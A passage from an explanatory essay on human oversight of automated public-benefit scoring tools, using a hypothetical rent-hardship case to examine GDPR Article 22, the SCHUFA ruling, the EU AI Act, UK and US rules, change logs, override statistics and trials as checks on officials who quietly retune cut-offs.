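| Can the agency justify it without choosing who should get money? | No | Yes |

The number of recommendations altered is a poor guide to whether a change counts as making a rule, because here the bug fix alters more of them. An agency could instead consult on changes to settings but not on changes to code. That would be easy to administer but also easy to evade, since subtracting five points from every score in the code has the same effect as raising the cut-off by five.

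It makes more sense to ask whether the edit brings the tool into line with a standard the agency has already publicly adopted. The bug fix does, so it adds nothing to the law. The 900 tenants should still hear about it and have a chance to correct their records, but the agency has no policy to consult on unless it wants to change the guide. No published standard requires a cut-off of 55 or 60, so the manager is making a new choice about who should receive help. Even if courts would let her call the cut-off guidance because Mr Pratt can override it, she should have to publish and explain it.

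This approach works only if the standard is clear. If the guide said only "arrears", the programmer would have to decide whether the month that Ms Doyle's brother partly paid for her still counts, given that she now owes him the money. That would be interpreting the rule, even if the change log called it something else.

One update can also contain both kinds of change. Suppose the manager sees that the bug fix will cut the number of payments, and so lowers the cut-off in the same update to bring the total back up. The log might record a single "arrears correction", and spending would stay the same. But some tenants would lose the supplement and others would gain it, and only the bug fix follows from the guide.

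## Human-oversight statutes and controls on tuning

A manager who hides a new cut-off inside an "arrears correction" may not break any rule about human oversight, because Mr Pratt still approves every claim. Most oversight laws concern what the approver can see, understand and change. Some also put duties on the people who build or tune the tool, but only for part of their work.

### Article 22 and the SCHUFA ruling

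The EU's main data protection law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Article 22 allows such decisions if they are necessary for a contract, if the person explicitly consents, or if EU or national law authorises them and provides suitable safeguards. A public agency would normally need such a law.

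If Ms Doyle lived in the EU, Article 22 read literally would not help her, because Mr Pratt approved her refusal. The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) read it more broadly in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA ruling. SCHUFA is a German company that predicts how likely people are to repay their debts. A lender refused a loan to a woman known as OQ, who then asked SCHUFA what data it held about her. SCHUFA told her her score and outlined its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It added that its customers made the actual decisions.

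The CJEU held that producing the score is itself a decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. A German court had found that banks refused a loan in almost all cases when the score was too low. The CJEU also said that counting only the bank's action as a decision would leave a gap in protection. SCHUFA would not have to explain its calculation, and the bank generally couldn't because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

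This puts legal duties on whoever produces the score. The score is unlawful unless one of the exceptions applies, and a national law that authorises it must require safeguards. According to the court, these include sound statistical methods, measures to reduce errors and prevent discrimination, and a right to human intervention. The prohibition applies even if the person affected does not invoke it.

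It is uncertain how far the ruling would help Ms Doyle, because SCHUFA and the bank were separate organisations, whereas the hardship agency runs its own tool and could explain it. Her case would be closer to OQ's if the agency bought scores from a contractor.

Verfassungsblog (2023), a website on constitutional law, stresses that the ruling depends on a factual finding about how banks behaved. The finding is an agreement rate for low scores, so it can't show how many applicants the banks would have refused without the score. The hardship agency's caseworkers refuse 92.5 per cent of tenants who score between 55 and 59. If a court considered that close enough to "almost all", the agency could lower the figure by encouraging a few more overrides, whether or not they were sensible.

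The required safeguards also don't specify where the cut-off should be. Two agencies can use the same scoring system, one that meets every statistical standard, and still set the cut-off for refusal at 60 in one agency and 55 in the other.

*Automated credit assessment* (2025), the EU Court of Justice's press release on case C-203/22, describes an Austrian phone company that refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check. The court held that the firm behind the check had to explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the customer could understand which of her data it had used and how. It could, for example, tell her how different data would have changed the result. Handing over the algorithm would not be enough. A firm that claims trade secrets must give the information to a regulator or court, which then decides how much the customer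 may see.

Under this ruling, Ms Doyle might learn that, with the same tool, another month of arrears would have taken her score above 60. To detect proxy control, she would need to know how a different version of the tool would have treated her actual record. That comparison would show that her record would have led to "pay" under last year's cut-off. The court's summary doesn't mention a comparison of this kind.

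Article 22 may soon change, because the European Commission proposed GDPR amendments in November 2025. According to AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, they would abandon the general ban and make automated decisions easier. An early draft by EU governments appeared to drop that change, according to the digital rights network EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). The governments agreed their negotiating position in October 2026, but talks can't begin until the European Parliament has agreed its own. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, gives February as the expected date.

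### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, adds duties for "high-risk" systems, including those that public bodies use to assess eligibility for essential benefits. Article 14 requires the provider, usually the developer, to design such a system so that people can oversee it effectively. They must be able to understand its limits, watch for automation bias, interpret its output, and override or stop it. Article 26 requires the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

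These duties would help Mr Pratt, because the agency would have to train him and managers could hardly ban him from overriding a recommendation. But neither article limits who may move the cut-off or requires anyone to announce the change.

Other parts of the Act come closer to regulating those who tune the tool. Providers must manage risks and keep technical documentation. If a system continues to learn during use, Article 15 requires providers to reduce the risk that biased outputs influence its later inputs. An agency that makes a "substantial modification" to a high-risk system takes on the provider's duties.

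A change counts as substantial only if the provider didn't plan for it in the original assessment and it affects the system's compliance or alters its purpose. A vendor who supplies an adjustable cut-off has presumably planned for agencies to adjust it, so raising it from 55 to 60 probably wouldn't count. The Act also may not cover a scoring table that officials write entirely by hand, because its definition of AI focuses on systems that infer how to produce their outputs. ICE's detention tool, which assigns fixed points for each offence, might fall outside such a definition.

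None of these duties applies to high-risk systems yet. An amending law of July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, credit scoring and public benefits, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by safety law. Rijo reports in *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (2026) that the Commission had wanted the dates to depend on when technical standards were ready, but the Parliament insisted on fixed deadlines.

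### British and American rules

Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 in British law. It allows most fully automated decisions if the organisation tells the person about the decision, lets them comment on it and contest it, and offers human intervention. The Act sets tighter limits on decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records.

These safeguards apply only if a decision had no meaningful human involvement. If Mr Pratt's review is meaningful, Ms Doyle loses the Act's specific right to contest an automated decision, although general data protection law and judicial review still protect her. The Act therefore gives the agency good reason to document how carefully Mr Pratt reads his files, but much less reason to document the cut-off. Ministers can also make regulations on what counts as meaningful involvement, which could bring a whole class of approvals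 under the safeguards or exclude it.

In the United States, an April 2025 memo from the White House budget office set minimum practices for federal agencies' use of "high-impact" AI, meaning systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions with legal or other significant effects. That wording fits Ms Doyle's case better than "solely", because a recommendation can be the principal basis for a decision that a person approves. Agencies had to test such systems before use, assess their likely impact, monitor them, train their operators, and provide human oversight and a way to appeal.

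People who tune a tool must comply with the testing and monitoring duties, but the memo set no specific rule for changing a cut-off. An agency's chief AI officer can also waive the practices, and a claimant probably couldn't sue to enforce them.

Other governments also focus on the approver. Green notes that Canada requires a person to make the final decision when federal agencies use high-risk AI. Washington State lets public agencies use facial recognition in high-impact decisions only with "meaningful human review".

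### Oversight as an empty procedure

*Proceduralizing control and discretion* (Koulu, 2020) explains why lawmakers find human oversight attractive. Legal procedures already assume that a person decides, so adding one to an automated process requires little reform. Compliance is also easy to prove, because the software records that someone pressed a button or ticked a box. But the record doesn't show whether that person thought about the case. Koulu warns that oversight can become an "empty procedural shell" that justifies automation without protecting anyone's rights.

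Like Bovens and Zouridis, she sees decisions moving "upstream" to the people who design the system. Turning officials into overseers may speed up this shift if they only rubber-stamp the results.

Who sets the aims of such a project may also matter. Koulu cites research from 1974 by Kenneth Laudon on computers in American public administration. Projects tended to focus on cutting costs, increasing central control and monitoring staff when an outside central authority set the objectives, but focused more on improving the organisation's internal work when it set its own. The technology has changed a great deal since then, but the finding is a reason to ask whether the caseworkers or the finance ministry came up with the hardship tool.

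Koulu still sees value in human decisions, because officials need discretion in exceptional circumstances and people want to feel heard. She also points out that regulations and internal guidelines limited officials' discretion long before computers did, and that many routine decisions require none. Her argument supports keeping human review mainly for cases where the facts are disputed or unusual, such as Ms Doyle's debt to her brother.

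Keeping human approval also has a practical benefit, since approvers sometimes catch a tool's mistakes before a decision takes effect, as Allegheny County's hotline staff and ICE's supervisors did.

Removing Mr Pratt and his colleagues would also give the manager more power. If the software decided alone, moving the cut-off from 55 to 60 would change the outcome of all 800 borderline claims instead of 640. Human approval usefully reduces the manager's influence in this example, but only by a fifth.

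### The Supervisor's conditions

The EU's data protection supervisor, the EDPS, takes its four conditions for effective oversight from research by Sterz and colleagues. The overseer must have a way to intervene, the information needed to judge the output, real authority to override it, and "fitting intentions", meaning a commitment to reducing risks for the people affected.

Poland's employment service shows how an agency can fail to meet requirements for human oversight. Between 2014 and 2019 it used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories, which determined how much support they received. Advisers were formally allowed to change the category, but they had heavy workloads, little training and no clear guidance on when to do so. Some local managers discouraged or banned overrides because they feared scrutiny from above.

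The four conditions describe the approver's position, so Mr Pratt could meet them all while a manager moved the cut-off without telling him. A broad reading of the information he needs could include the current cut-off, the date of the last change and the reason for it. He would then at least know when the system had started marking tenants like Ms Doyle "refuse".

The EDPS also recommends having two people review important decisions. The second can check the first one's answer, or both can decide without knowing what the other chose. The EDPS notes that independent reviews avoid the influence of the first answer. The tool can still influence both people if they see its recommendation, so the hardship agency would learn more by hiding the recommendation from one of them.

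Some of the other proposals in the EDPS report could apply to people who tune the tool. The report cites Johann Laux's idea of "institutionalised distrust", which means designing oversight on the assumption that people make mistakes and have interests of their own. Laux recommends several safeguards for the people and bodies that oversee algorithms: written justifications, limited terms of office, collective decisions, narrow mandates, access to the courts and transparency. A manager who can alter 800 recommendations with one setting seems to need these safeguards at least as much as Mr Pratt does. The EDPS offers its proposals as practical advice, not as an interpretation of the law.

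### Recording changes and dividing responsibility

A public log could list each version of the tool, what changed, who requested the change, who approved it and why. It could also compare the old and new versions' results on the same past claims. The entry for the new cut-off might read "55 to 60, requested by the finance office to stay within budget, 800 recommendations change from pay to refuse".

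Such a log would show manual changes, including new weights, prompts and menu options. For retraining, it would have to list the data and the labels so that an outsider could see whether the agency had trained the new model on approvers' decisions instead of evictions.

The agency could also publish a cryptographic hash of each version, a short code calculated from the software that changes if anyone alters the files. The hash reveals nothing about how the tool works, but a court could use it to check that the version the agency hands over matches the published hash.

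A manager could evade the log by combining several changes in one entry or by giving a reason as vague as "alignment with priorities". She could also use training sessions to influence caseworkers' decisions without changing the software. If the agency uses a vendor's language model, the vendor may update it without the agency changing anything, so the log would also need to record the model's version.

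Agencies may object that a detailed log would help people cheat, especially if the tool is used to detect fraud. This justifies withholding some weights from the public, but not from a regulator. An independent body could decide what to release, as in the CJEU's approach to trade secrets.

The evidence that logs help comes mostly from cases in which outsiders obtained an agency's records. Evans and Koulish needed a lawsuit to trace ICE's edits, while Amsterdam gave journalists several versions of its model. These cases show that good records make proxy control easier to find, but not whether officials would behave differently if they knew the public would read each entry.

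A log records who was responsible for a change but doesn't stop one person from requesting, making and approving it. Accountants have long dealt with a similar risk by separating duties, so that the person who authorises a payment isn't the one who makes it. If the hardship agency did the same, the finance office could ask for lower spending but couldn't edit the tool. The technical team would estimate the effect of each possible cut-off, and an official responsible for the scheme would choose one and sign for it.

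This would make it harder for a finance officer to get a new cut-off with an unrecorded phone call, or for managers to edit a tool just to improve their own figures. A separate reviewer might have asked ICE headquarters for better evidence before headquarters changed the scores to reduce overrides.

The separation may be purely formal if everyone involved answers to the same minister. The finance office could also set a budget so tight that only one cut-off fits it, leaving the responsible official no choice.

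Outside advisers don't solve the problem unless they have some power. In 2020 the exam regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to standardise British school grades, and about 40 per cent of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. According to the EDPS, Ofqual's external advisory group had no power to change how Ofqual applied the algorithm. Failures like this support the case for dividing responsibility properly, but nobody seems to have directly tested whether doing so reduces proxy control in public agencies.

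### Testing outcomes and publishing overrides

An agency can compare each version's predictions with what later happened to people. This is the best way to detect an edit or retraining that copies approvers' preferences. It can also expose a badly chosen target, but only if the test measures something other than that target. For the health-care software that predicted costs, for example, the test could measure illness.

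Testing the predictions won't reveal a change in the cut-off, because Ms Doyle's score is 57 either way. To judge the cut-off, the agency needs to know what the money achieves. Suppose 200 tenants score 57 and the budget covers only 100, so the agency chooses by lottery. If landlords file to evict 30 of the tenants without the supplement and 10 of those with it, paying 100 such tenants prevents about 20 filings. The minister can compare this with the benefit at other scores when setting the cut-off. A lottery would have to be lawful, and it is hard to defend if the agency could afford to pay everyone.

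Officials can manipulate outcome tests by choosing a convenient measure, using a short follow-up period, or leaving out people whose outcomes are missing. Such tests can still reveal real problems, as Amsterdam's live trial of its welfare tool did.

Overrides are quicker to count than evictions, but the total can be misleading. The hardship agency's figures for the 800 borderline claims show why it should publish them by direction:

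| | Cut-off of 55 | Cut-off of 60 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tool recommends | Pay | Refuse |
| Overrides in favour of paying | 0 | 60 |
| Overrides in favour of refusing | 100 | 0 |
| Tenants who receive the supplement | 700 | 60 |

Total overrides fall from 100 to 60, which the manager could present as a sign that the tool has improved. But caseworkers used to refuse some tenants whom the tool would have paid, and now they pay some whom it would refuse. An outsider who saw the overrides broken down by direction could tell that the tool had become stricter, even if the agency had kept the new cut-off secret.

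An agency could defeat this control by making no recommendation in disputed cases, as ICE did when it left more decisions to supervisors, so the agency should also publish the number of cases without a recommendation. The figures would still leave out cases in which caseworkers avoid an override by changing what they enter.

Such data can be useful. In ICE's records, Koulish and Calvo found a gap in override rates between low-risk and high-risk cases that a single overall rate would have hidden. But they were outside researchers, and they found it years later. Nobody seems to have tested whether regular publication would discourage an agency from tuning its tool.

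### Trials of the tool and the approver together

A tool can perform well alone and still lead officials to worse decisions, so agencies should test the tool and the officials together. The EDPS describes an experiment by the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's research service, in which about 1,400 professionals made hiring and lending decisions, some of them with recommendations from an AI system. Only one of the two systems used was designed to reduce bias. The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and they tended to put their organisation's interests ahead of fairness. A test of the software alone could have identified the fairer system, but it couldn't have shown that the professionals would fail to filter out the other system's bias.

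Joint trials can also show how much the menu or wording affects approvers' decisions. The hardship agency could give half its caseworkers the usual choice of "pay" or "refuse" and let the others also choose to pay for three months and then review the claim. If caseworkers chose this third option for many tenants they would otherwise have refused, the designers' two-option menu had been affecting outcomes.

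The trial's results depend on what the agency measures. If it counts only speed or agreement, it may approve a tool that makes caseworkers careless. The agency might also give caseworkers more time during the trial than they will have afterwards, or change the tool after the trial.

The strongest evidence that such trials are feasible comes from child welfare. Grimon and Mills's trial shows that an agency can randomise the use of a tool in a sensitive service and measure outcomes that matter to the people it serves, although the teams in that trial saw only a score.

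An agency can keep running smaller tests after a trial ends. In airport security, threat image projection software inserts fictional weapons into X-ray images at unpredictable times and shows screeners whether they found them. The hardship agency could likewise mix practice claims into Mr Pratt's ordinary work, though it couldn't tell from his answers whether someone had moved the cut-off for real claims.

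### Justifying a tool before adopting it

Green proposes "institutional oversight", which would put the burden of proof on the agency before anyone uses the tool. The agency would first have to explain in writing why an algorithm suits the decision. If the tool violated fundamental rights or was untrustworthy, adding a human approver would not make it acceptable. The agency would also need evidence that its form of human oversight works and that the algorithm improves people's decisions. It would then publish this justification, which would need public review and approval before the agency could use the tool.

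This would expose choices people make long before Mr Pratt sees a file, including the target, the menu and the vendor's settings. The agency would have to defend using eviction filings to measure serious risk, and critics could ask about tenants who leave before their landlord goes to court. Under the AI Act, public bodies will have to assess how many high-risk systems affect fundamental rights before first using them. But they will only have to notify a regulator of the results, whereas Green wants the agency to wait for approval.

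His demand for evidence can be hard to meet, because an agency may not know whether a tool improves its officials' decisions until they have used it. The public body that reviews the justification could solve this by approving a limited trial first. Without that option, the rule might have blocked the child-welfare trial as well as tools that should have been blocked.

Agencies might also treat the justification as another form to fill in, which would repeat the problem Koulu describes. Because they would write it themselves, they could choose the most favorable studies. Green's proposal rests on evidence that ordinary human oversight fails, but there is less direct evidence that it would work. The closest court test was in Arkansas, where a duty to consult delayed the home-care formula but didn't stop the state from adopting the same method later.

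The agency could most easily evade the proposal by winning approval for one version and then tuning it. Requiring new approval for every edit would delay urgent corrections, much as full notice and comment would. The agency could instead ask for approval of a range, such as any cut-off between 50 and 60. It could then still turn 640 payments into refusals by raising the cut-off from 55 to 60 without new approval, so the justification would need to state how many tenants would receive the supplement at each cut-off in the range.
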